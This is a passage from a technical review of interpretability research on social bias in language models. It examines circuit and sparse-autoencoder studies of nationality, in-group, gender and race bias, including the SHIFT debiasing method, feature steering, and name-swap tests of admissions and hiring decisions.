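The gender circuits were fairly stable. Their top edges overlapped substantially between the sentence about a mistake and the one about a miracle. The nationality circuits were not stable. Adding "As expected," to the prompt hardly changes its meaning, but the top edges with and without the phrase had minimal overlap.

The sentiment of the models' output changed between the prompts, as the edges did. In GPT-2 small, the short prompt produced mainly positive words for 92 nationalities and the longer one for 141, so the two extra words switched at least 49 nationalities to mainly positive. In GPT-2 large, the number fell from 139 to 69, so at least 70 switched in the other direction. The positive circuits for the two prompts therefore come from partly different sets of nationalities, which may explain some of the difference between them. It also means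 that the method hardly traced a stable bias about Afghans or any other nationality in these models.

Chandna and colleagues found substantial overlap between the circuits for positive and negative leanings, and almost none between those for nationality and gender. They take the second result as evidence that biases are modular and specialised. A simpler reading is that the nationality prompts are completed with an adjective and the gender prompts with a word like "him", so different edges would matter even in a model with no bias. The overlap between the positive and negative circuits also fits this reading, since both produce adjectives.

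Fine-tuning changed the circuits too. One version of each model was trained on positive sentences about every country, and another on Shakespeare. The Shakespeare training left the bias unchanged but noticeably changed which edges ranked highest. Since several circuits can produce the same behaviour, the computation itself may have changed, or only the ranking. In either case, an auditor could not use a list of edges from before an update to decide where to look afterwards.

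Chandna and colleagues also tried to use the circuits for repair. While the model ran, they replaced the signals on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 large and 3,000 in Llama-2 with signals from a corrupted prompt. They then did the same while the model took two unrelated tests. CoLA asks whether a sentence is acceptable English, and CoNLL-2003 asks for the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The results for the nationality circuits were:

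| Model | Prompt | Bias | Grammar (CoLA) | Names (CoNLL-2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Short | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
| GPT-2 small | "As expected," | −30.4% | −18.1% | −12.6% |
| GPT-2 large | Short | +8.9% | −3.1% | −6.0% |
| GPT-2 large | "As expected," | −71.3% | −4.7% | −3.4% |
| Llama-2 | Short | −9.2% | −2.1% | −0.01% |
| Llama-2 | "As expected," | −35.4% | −0.01% | +0.01% |

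Chandna and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between removing bias and keeping general ability. GPT-2 small shows this trade-off, but Llama-2 lost over a third of its measured bias on the longer prompt with almost no loss of general ability. Corrupting edges in GPT-2 large made the bias slightly worse on one prompt and removed most of it on the other. Where general ability did fall, this loss is also hard to attribute to the bias edges in particular. For the grammar test, the corrupted signals came from a copy of the sentence in which "XYZ" replaced every noun, and feeding those signals into any 400 edges might impair a judgement about grammar.

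### "We" and "they"

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (October 2026), Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues added the missing control. They looked for the connections behind a preference for one's own group in the two GPT-2 models, Llama-2 7B and the newer Llama-3 8B. Their 660 prompts combine 165 identities, such as liberals, nurses, Yankees fans and homeless people, with four sentence forms. A typical prompt is "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and the version for the other group ends in "They are so". To score the next word, they used a published list that rates 10,219 English words for happiness from 1 to 9, and counted words above 6 as positive and below 4 as negative. The list rates each word by itself, which avoids the problem with the sentiment classifier.

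They used the same two metrics and again tried two corruptions, replacing the identity with "abc" or swapping "we" for "they". The first usually gave a smaller gap between the circuit and the full model, so they used it with $L_1$ for the main experiments. This is a questionable choice for a study of "us" and "them". Because the pronoun is the same in both inputs, the circuits mostly leave out the components that distinguish "we" from "they" and show how the models respond to the word "liberals" as opposed to "abc".

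Prama and colleagues extracted their circuits using $L_1$, a next-word metric that does not show the expected bias toward "we". A higher $L_1$ means happier continuations, and the full models scored slightly higher on the "they" prompts than on the "we" prompts in all four cases, for example 0.293 against 0.277 in GPT-2 small and 0.246 against 0.175 in Llama-2. The expected bias is probably real, because it does appear in longer text. When each model wrote 30 tokens for 75 matched pairs of prompts, the average sentiment was higher for "we" than for "they" by 0.057 to 0.108, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.15 within each group.

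### What 30 edges recover

For each model, Prama and colleagues ablated everything except the 30 highest-scoring edges and reported the absolute gap between the full model's score and the circuit's:

$$\Delta = \left|L(\text{full model}) - L(\text{top 30 edges})\right|$$

They say that the circuits recover a substantial portion of the bias signal. A gap is hard to judge without the size of the signal, however, and the full models' scores are small as well. In GPT-2 small the full score for in-group positivity is 0.277 and the gap is 0.168. If the circuit falls short of the full model, it scores 0.277 − 0.168 = 0.109, and 0.109 / 0.277 is 39% of the signal. The same calculation for the main setting gives:

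| Model | "We": full score | "We": gap | "We": share recovered | "They": full score | "They": gap | "They": share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 39% | 0.293 | 0.203 | 31% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 14% | 0.289 | 0.220 | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 19% | 0.246 | 0.209 | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 36% | 0.267 | 0.190 | 29% |

The average recovery is about a quarter. Llama-2 looks like the best result because it has the smallest gap for "we" prompts, but it had the least to recover and recovers only 19%. Prama and colleagues prefer $L_1$ for its smaller gaps, but $L_2$ recovers a larger share in six of the eight comparisons with the "abc" corruption.

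These shares assume that the circuit scores below the full model. Because $\Delta$ has no sign, the GPT-2 small circuit could instead score 0.445, which is 161% of the full model's score and no more faithful. The shares also omit a baseline, and the true figures would be lower if a network with every edge ablated still produced some pleasant words. The 30 edges are less than 0.01% of the 542,257 in each Llama model, so recovering even a fifth of the signal with so few would be a striking concentration, though most of the signal would remain unexplained.

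Circuit size also varies between analyses. The faithfulness figures are for 30 edges, the diagrams show up to 60, and the comparisons of layers and of fine-tuned models use 300. The patching experiments use 1 to 10% of all edges, or about 5,400 to 54,000 in the Llama models. The gap for 30 edges does not show how faithful a set of 300 would be.

The 300-edge circuits for "we" and "they" prompts shared 76% of their edges in GPT-2 small, 69% in GPT-2 large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Two random sets of edges would share less than 1%, but any two searches on similar sentences should exceed that. A better baseline would be the overlap between two searches on different samples of "we" prompts. In the copying study, repeated searches of the same kind differed by more than half of their combined edges in the largest model.

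Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts, preserved 92% of the edges in GPT-2 small's "we" circuit but only 2% in Llama-2's. Fine-tuning meant to balance sentiment towards the two groups preserved 98% of the edges in GPT-2 small but none of the "we" circuit in Llama-3, although Llama-3's circuit for both kinds of prompt together kept 84% of its edges. These percentages cover only the models' top 300 edges out of hundreds of thousands, so small shifts in many scores could change which edges are included without much change in what the model computes.

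### Random edges did as much damage

Prama and colleagues also claim that the bias is concentrated. Their evidence is that removing the top 5% of edges cuts the "EAP score" by about 90% or more in most cases. That score is the search method's estimate of importance, so this shows that the estimates are concentrated. When they patched the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 small and measured the bias itself, the bias fell by 5.7%. In Llama-3 it fell by 35.6% with the top 1% of edges and by 35.4% with the top 10%.

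For comparison, they patched the same number of edges, chosen at random from the highly active ones. Besides the grammar test, they used HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short scene. The table shows the changes after patching 1% of the edges.

| Model | Bias: top edges | Bias: random edges | Grammar: top edges | Grammar: random edges | HellaSwag: top edges | HellaSwag: random edges |
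|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −3.2% | −1.6% | −9.3% | −13.0% | −7.0% | −5.5% |
| GPT-2 large | −14.8% | −5.7% | −12.3% | −15.8% | −23.7% | −29.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | −26.4% | −6.3% | −18.2% | −16.4% | −64.2% | −65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | −35.6% | −9.9% | −20.7% | −19.0% | −54.0% | −50.4% |

The top edges reduced the bias two to four times as much as random ones, which is the best evidence in the study that EAP found something relevant. Performance on the other two tests fell by about the same amount in both cases.

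Prama and colleagues interpret the damage as entanglement, meaning that the pathways for bias also serve general language ability. But the results do not meet their criterion for entanglement, which was more damage than the random controls caused. The table shows that overwriting 1% of the active connections in these models does a lot of harm, whichever connections they are. In GPT-2 small, perplexity (lower is better) rose by 440 when the top edges were overwritten and by about 1.6 million when random ones were. A model that guessed uniformly at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257.

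The reduction in bias is hard to interpret because the model is so badly damaged. When a model's predictions become close to noise, it spreads probability over more words, and the share going to happy words among the top candidates falls. Prama and colleagues acknowledge that this disruption may account for part of the reduction, and present the experiment as a diagnostic, not a method of removing bias.

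### Circuits that serve every task

Harm to unrelated abilities also occurs with tasks other than bias. Li and Subramani measured how specific circuits are to their tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions. A task's circuit contained every node that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. They built separate circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks and from single neurons, using two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with one designed to conserve importance from layer to layer.

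The specificity gap is the harm from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average harm from ablating the other tasks' circuits. Consistency is the share of a single example's circuit that is also in the common circuit.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap (points of accuracy) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
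| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

With heads and MLP blocks, the average gap is small because the circuits share many parts. Only the addition circuit had clearly specialised parts. Ablating the parts it did not share with another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Prama and colleagues list the top three edges in the "we" and "they" circuits for each model and condition, and all 36 also start at an MLP block. A repair that corrupts those edges would probably harm grammar, whether or not the harm is related to bias.

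Neurons avoid this problem, but those that mattered for one example rarely mattered for the next. In one model, Li and Subramani also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's signals into many separate features. These were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. If bias behaves like these tasks, an auditor would have to choose between a description that applies to most applicants but also to unrelated tasks such as arithmetic, and one that is specific to the bias but changes from applicant to applicant.

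The two search methods also found different circuits for the same task. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of 0.23 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit), and their neuron circuits had an overlap of 0.16. The overlap between two different tasks' circuits, both found by EAP-IG, was 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Replacing signals with averages instead of zeros left the main results unchanged. Li and Subramani did not test bias or tasks that involve writing longer text. Their circuits are sets of nodes, whereas an edge circuit can be more selective about what it removes.

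More targeted ablation may work better for particular biases. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller ablated sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Ablating features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise demographic groups from names. This is a counterexample to the idea that bias and useful knowledge are inseparable, though recognising a group from a name does not test grammar or general language ability.

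### From adjectives to decisions

A circuit that reproduced all of a model's tendency to follow "Afghan people are so" with unpleasant words would describe an association the model has learned. That tendency could itself be harmful in a chatbot or a writing tool, but the circuit would not show how the model handles an Afghan applicant's loan application, where nationality appears next to income, debts and instructions about how to decide. The prompt describes no individual and asks for no decision, so it cannot show whether the model wrongly refuses qualified applicants.

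Measures of bias often disagree even on text. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared metrics based on word probabilities with metrics that test whether one sentence follows from another, and found very low correlation between them. They recommend using both, along with tests on real applications. In the "us versus them" study, the ranking of the four models by in-group positivity was exactly the reverse of their ranking on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two standard tests of stereotyping. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a circuit for one of these measures clearly can't replace a circuit for the others.

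It is just as uncertain whether these results carry over to practical use. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that correlations between gender and occupation in seven models changed between tasks, and recommends replacing "trick tests" with evaluations that resemble real use and have an identifiable link to a harm. Sentence completions about nationalities are a clear example of the tests it criticises.

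An experiment could settle whether the edges behind a model's sentence completions also affect its decisions. A researcher could identify the edges using sentence completions, patch them while the same model judges pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality, and count how many decisions change compared with patching random edges. If few did, the model's adjectives and its lending decisions would depend on different edges, and the sentiment circuit would not help explain a refusal. Neither Chandna and colleagues nor Prama and colleagues tested their edges on a decision.

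## A classifier that judged occupation by gender

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier to tell from a short biography whether a person is a nurse or a professor, using data in which gender alone was enough to predict the job. They then used a circuit to find and remove the gender signal, and tested the edited classifier on biographies where gender did not predict the job.

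### Nurses and professors

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a 2019 dataset that labels each one with the person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses. A rule based on profession and a rule based on gender both fit these examples perfectly, just as the group marker and the postcode both fitted the loan decisions in the earlier made-up example. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and the two rules give different answers for the female professors and male nurses.

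Each answer on the test set received two scores. Profession accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's job. Gender accuracy is the share that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that used only the job would score 100% on profession accuracy and 50% on gender accuracy, and one that used only gender would score the reverse.

They built classifiers on two language models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters), without changing the models themselves. For Pythia, they averaged the signals in the second-to-last layer over the whole biography and trained a linear classifier on the average. Its predictions matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. Since the four groups are equal in size, these figures imply that it classified about 99% of the male professors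 and female nurses correctly, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

### Splitting a signal into features

To repair the classifier, a person has to understand what the nodes in its circuit represent. Pythia's neurons are poor nodes for this purpose because they are often hard to interpret. One neuron with a large effect on the classifier is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on words with capital letters or numbers, and the researchers could not tell whether it was more related to gender or to jobs.

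They used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a signal $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features taken from a very large set:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each feature $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, and the number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, usually zero, measures how active it is. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every input, and the error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part of the signal that the features don't capture. In a made-up example, the signal at the word "she" in a nurse's biography might be 3.1 times a feature for female pronouns, plus 0.8 times a feature for medical text, plus $\mathbf{b}$ and an error.

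With $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for the signal rebuilt without its error term, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained the autoencoders on about two billion tokens of ordinary text and gave each one 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the signal. Training doesn't specify which features to look for, so a person has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

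### Building the circuit

The search resembles EAP-IG, with features as nodes in place of attention heads and MLP blocks:

1. Rewrite the signals from every attention layer, MLP block and residual stream as features plus an error term. The signals keep exactly the same values, so the model's output doesn't change, but every feature is now a separate node.
2. Choose a score. For the classifier, it is the loss on the correct label, which is low when the classifier is confidently right.
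3. For every feature and error term, estimate how the score would change if that node were zero, using ten steps.
4. Add up each node's effects over all the words in a biography, and average over biographies.
5. Keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold, then estimate and filter the edges between them in a similar way.

A biography has no natural counterpart to use as a corrupted input, so step 3 uses zero instead. Zero is easier to justify for features than for heads, because most features are zero most of the time.

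Marks and colleagues tested the faithfulness of such circuits on a grammar task, choosing between verb forms like "has" and "have". In Pythia, about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. In Gemma, the figures were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. These scores leave out the first third of each circuit, which mostly handles specific words that differ between the training and test sentences. The feature circuits also include error terms, each covering a whole signal rather than a single direction, so the comparison with neurons is somewhat unfair.

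### Removing the gender features

The repair method, SHIFT, relies on human judgement. The circuit for the Pythia classifier had 67 features and the one for Gemma had 46. For each feature, a person read the passages where it was most active and looked at which words it made the model more likely to produce. One feature was active on words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another was active on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, set them to zero, and retrained the linear classifier on the original biased data.

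The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set in percent. "Worst" is the profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
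| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen using test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen using test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

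After SHIFT and retraining, both classifiers matched the oracle's profession accuracy, and their gender accuracy fell almost to 50%, the level expected if they ignored gender. Gender still perfectly predicted the label in the retraining data, so retraining could have restored the shortcut, but it did not. This suggests that the removed features carried most of the gender information the classifiers could use.

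Removing the same number of random features changed nothing, so the choice of features mattered. Human judgement picked features about as well as a method that had the unfair advantage of using the gender labels in the balanced set. Removing neurons picked with the same advantage worked much worse than SHIFT. It only partly helped the Pythia classifier and made the Gemma classifier worse than the original, because the neurons that carry gender also carry information about the job.

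The keyword classifier is the strongest alternative to SHIFT. Its only input is each biography's similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure", so it gets little information about gender. In Gemma, it beat the version of SHIFT without retraining by 14 points, but someone has to know in advance which words matter for the job.

This is better evidence than any of the repairs to GPT-2 or to nationality bias. Every biography has a correct answer, so if the bias metric dropped only because the model was broken, the model would also give more wrong answers. The balanced data is a fair test because the people who chose the features did not use it. The output is also a judgement about an individual, and a wrong one could matter. The test counts errors for the worst-treated group separately instead of averaging them with the other groups' errors.

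SHIFT removes nodes and ignores edges, so its success supports the list of features but not the claimed connections between them. The test also relies on balanced, correctly labelled biographies, which a real auditor would rarely have. Anyone who had them could train the oracle without using the circuit. SHIFT is most useful when such data are missing, but its results can't be checked this way without them.

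### Deleting the words instead

Bias in Bios may also be too easy a test. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* repeated the Pythia experiment but removed only the ten of the 55 features that come directly after the word embedding. Profession accuracy was 85.6% and worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

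In the post's simplest experiment, which used no autoencoder, the author deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training data and trained a classifier on an early layer of Pythia. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, the same as SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave only 86.5%.

A commenter who accepts this criticism argues that the experiment shows SHIFT works as intended, because the classifier did not recover gender from the remaining signals, but not that SHIFT beats simpler methods. The commenter worries that SHIFT may have succeeded only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, and sees very weak evidence that it would work more generally. SHIFT still has the advantage that it can reveal a shortcut nobody had suspected, while deleting words requires knowing the shortcut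 beforehand.

That advantage matters more for race than for gender. English biographies state gender in almost every sentence, but an application usually indicates race indirectly, through a name, a school, a neighbourhood or an organisation. Deleting a fixed list of words would miss many of these clues, and a feature for race might catch them if the autoencoder had learned one. But a search for race features in a lending model failed.

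### What the features miss

An autoencoder never reproduces the signal exactly. In Pythia, the error terms account for 1 to 17% of a signal's variance, depending on the layer. Marks and colleagues keep them in the circuit as nodes, which makes the circuit more accurate but leaves part of it uninterpretable. When they removed the error terms from the residual stream in the grammar task, the model's performance collapsed. Some information about a protected attribute could therefore pass through the error terms, where someone inspecting the features would miss it.

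Circuits small enough to read in full are also not very faithful to the model's behaviour. The grammar circuit that Marks and colleagues chose to study in detail had 86 nodes and explained 21% of Pythia's behaviour. The equivalent circuit in Gemma had 223 nodes and also explained 21%.

Features can also mix meanings, although raters gave those in the biography circuit an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, against 36.0 for neurons with a large effect on the same task. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, who probably find features easier to read than most people would. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an explainer from September 2026, reports that many features turned out vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with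 no logical connection to religion, and different teams that mapped the same model got different maps. If a feature for "women" also responded to hospitals, removing it would damage the classifier's legitimate judgement, but keeping it would leave part of the bias.

### Steering features in a larger model

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested what happens when researchers rely on the labels. The team picked 29 of the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or politics, and added each one to the model's signals at different strengths while the model answered test questions. The model's general knowledge was largely intact at strengths between −5 and 5, but declined sharply beyond that range for all 29 features.

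Increasing the strength of a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, within the safe range, raised the model's gender-bias score on BBQ, a question-answering test of stereotypes, by 10%. It also raised the age-bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't especially active in text about age. In a separate test on political opinions, a feature for anti-abortion views shifted the model's answers on immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration shifted them by 3.9%.

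The team traces this to how it labelled the features. A label summarises the texts in which a feature is active, which may not match the feature's effect on the output. SHIFT partly avoids the problem because it selects features by their estimated effect on the classifier before interpreting them. But the decision to remove a feature still depends on the same kind of label.

Two features did reduce bias broadly. Turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3%, with reductions of 17% for age and 7% for disability, and didn't reduce accuracy on the test. Turning up "Neutrality and Impartiality" also lowered bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy. These features appear to make the model more cautious in general, so we can learn little from them about where a particular bias comes from. In preliminary experiments on political questions,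 ordinary changes to the prompt were about as precise as steering, and they don't require an autoencoder.

Later studies have mostly steered models with directions fitted to a specific bias. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) fits one direction for each of eight kinds of bias, using 300 examples, and applies it at the layer where the examples separate most cleanly. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, extract a gender direction without labelled examples and report that adjusting the model's signals along it reduces gender bias. Both methods can change the output without identifying which components write or read the direction, so they are more useful for repairing a model than for explaining it.

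### Removing the bias without the knowledge

A classifier for professions can work without any information about gender, but a general-purpose model may need it to translate a text or answer a question about history. Shan and Mueller tested whether bias can be separated from the ability to recognize gender and race in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and asked it to assign a gender or race to each. For names, it chose the correct gender 87.3% of the time and the correct race 94.9% of the time. The 41 professions have no correct answer, so Shan and Mueller measured bias on them as the KL divergence between the model's answers and an even split. By this measure, a model that assigned a quarter of engineers to each of four races would be unbiased.

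They chose 100 features per layer in different ways and set them to zero. Attribution picks features with a large estimated effect on the answer. Correlation picks features that are active whenever a group is mentioned or predicted. The results depended heavily on the choice:

- For gender, removing features chosen by attribution on the name task cut the profession bias by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition.
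- For race, the same approach cut the bias by 34.2% and cost 2.1% of name accuracy.
- Removing only the features that both methods picked could raise race bias by more than 95%.
- Removing the features that correlated with race in the profession task cost 14.5% of name accuracy and hardly reduced the bias.

In a third task, the model had to name the level of education each profession needs, with American labour statistics as the reference. Correlation lowered the bias by 30.7%, but attribution raised it by 75.5% because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost everything.

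Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition use independent mechanisms, but they also describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognising race. Their figures support a narrower claim, that some sets of features can be removed with little harm to recognition, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. Some occupations also got worse despite the average gains. Removing the race features moved engineers and sheriffs much closer to an even split, but moved janitors and carpenters further from one.

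Their most useful finding for an auditor is that the features with the largest effect mostly responded to formal phrasing, technical vocabulary and academic language, not to race or gender. Anyone applying SHIFT would probably have kept these features, since they look relevant to a profession. An auditor who looks only for features about a protected group may therefore miss proxies that account for much of the effect.

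### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the idea of feature circuits to larger models with attribution graphs. They first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. They then run the model on one prompt with the transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, hold the attention patterns at their original values, and add error terms to make up for any mismatch. With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature $t$ is, apart from a constant, a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

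$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of node $s$, which can be a feature, a word or an error term, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is an edge of the graph, and the researchers delete weak edges until the graph is small enough to read.

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, which is closer to what a rejected applicant would want than an average over thousands of cases. But it describes a substitute network, so researchers have to confirm it by changing the same features in the original model. It also does not explain the attention patterns. If a hiring model attended more to a gap in employment when the applicant had a woman's name, the graph would show the gap's effect but not why the model attended to it more.

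*Micro-experiment*, an informal study posted online, used this kind of tracing to examine gender in Gemma-2-2B. Gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation among the features that strongly promoted the output "woman", compared with 28.8% among those that strongly promoted "man". Turning the female features down very slightly changed the answer from "woman" to "man", but turning the male features down much further never produced a female word. The author concludes that the model treats people as male by default, though a quick check suggested that the default is female in Spanish.

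The experiment is small and concerns a choice of word, not a decision about a person. If the result holds, it complicates any audit that relies on reading features. The graph of a man's application might contain almost no gender features because the model assumed from the start that the applicant was a man, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that gender played no part.

### Neurons again, and the end of a research programme

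Researchers have started to doubt that neurons are unreadable, the claim on which the case for autoencoders rests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can also be small. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in large models are understandable without any second network. He attributes the earlier confusion to weak tools and ordinary design flaws in older models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. If this holds for decisions about people, an auditor could apply SHIFT to neurons without training autoencoders or dealing with unreadable error terms. However, none of this work tested bias in such decisions, and neurons did not work in Pythia,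 which is a tiny model.

Meanwhile, the largest teams have moved away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Anthropic's team, which had developed attribution graphs, followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

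Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Lindsey's reasons for the change concern misbehaving AI agents, not discrimination, but the change still directly affects fairness work, because auditors cannot expect a complete circuit for a modern model's decision about an applicant soon. SHIFT required a narrow decision, a list of features that a person could read, and test cases in which job and gender would lead to different answers, but not a complete circuit.

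## Race and gender in simulated admissions and hiring

Most admissions and hiring decisions have no correct label, unlike the biographies in the nurse and professor experiment, so researchers compare a model's decisions about the same applicant under different names. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) did this with two small language models, then looked for where the models encode race in their signals.

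### One profile, four names

Nguyen and Tan built each admissions profile from a randomly drawn grade average between 1.0 and 4.0, zero to eight student clubs and zero to three strong recommendation letters, then added one of 20 American universities and a first name. Their hiring profiles cover 40 jobs and list years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals. The name is the only cue to race. They used 100 names for each of four groups, taking the White, Black and Latino names from an earlier study and the Asian names from GPT-4. The model answers "Yes" or "No" for each profile.

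Their bias metric, BiasScore, measures how often the decision changes with the name:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(\{D(q_i, r) : r \in \text{Race}\}\big)$$

Here $D(q_i, r)$ is 1 if the model accepts the applicant with qualifications $q_i$ under a name associated with race $r$, and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the four races. $\sigma$ is 0 if all four names get the same answer, 0.43 if one name gets a different answer from the other three, and 0.5 if the names split two against two, so the score runs from 0 to 50.

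Gemma 2B, an early Google model, scored 13.54 on admissions, so its answer depended on the name for 27 to 31% of profiles. It accepted 62.0% of applicants with White names, 58.0% with Asian names, 51.8% with Latino names and 49.8% with Black names. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.79 on hiring, so its answer depended on the name for more than half of the profiles. It hired 83% of applicants with Asian names and 50% of those with White names.

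These scores do not control for the effect of changing the name itself. A model that reacted erratically to individual names, with no pattern by race, would also score above zero. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that rank résumés against job advertisements. Changing the race or gender that a name suggests pushed 46% of résumés out of the top five on average, but changes unrelated to any group, such as a few typos or different line breaks, sometimes disturbed the ranking about as much. Swapping in a second name from the same group would show how much of BiasScore is due to race.

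Nguyen and Tan chose their prompts because the models showed bias on them. With other wordings, the models accepted everyone, rejected everyone or treated the groups alike. Choosing prompts this way is reasonable for studying a mechanism, but it doesn't show how common the bias is.

Adding a sentence that told Gemma not to discriminate increased its bias in admissions, raising its BiasScore from 13.54 to 19.60, and lowered its acceptance rate by 25 points. A sentence rejecting affirmative action made Gemma reject every applicant, which earns a perfect BiasScore of 0. The study therefore reports the change in acceptance rate alongside the BiasScore.

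### Distributed alignment search

To find where the models encode race, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method based on a theory called causal abstraction. Under this theory, a simple algorithm describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. For an admissions model, the algorithm might combine a variable for race with variables for grades and letters. The variable for race need not sit in any single neuron or head, so DAS looks for a subspace, a set of directions in a layer's signals:

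1. Pick a target application and a source application with a different name and different qualifications. In one of their pairs the target is Scott, with a grade average of 3.46 and eight clubs, and the source is Deandre, with 1.61 and none.
2. Work out which answer a change of name alone should produce. Nguyen and Tan did not write an admissions algorithm for this. They ran the model itself on Scott's qualifications with Deandre's name. The model accepts Scott but rejects the same profile under the name Deandre, so the answer to aim for is "No".
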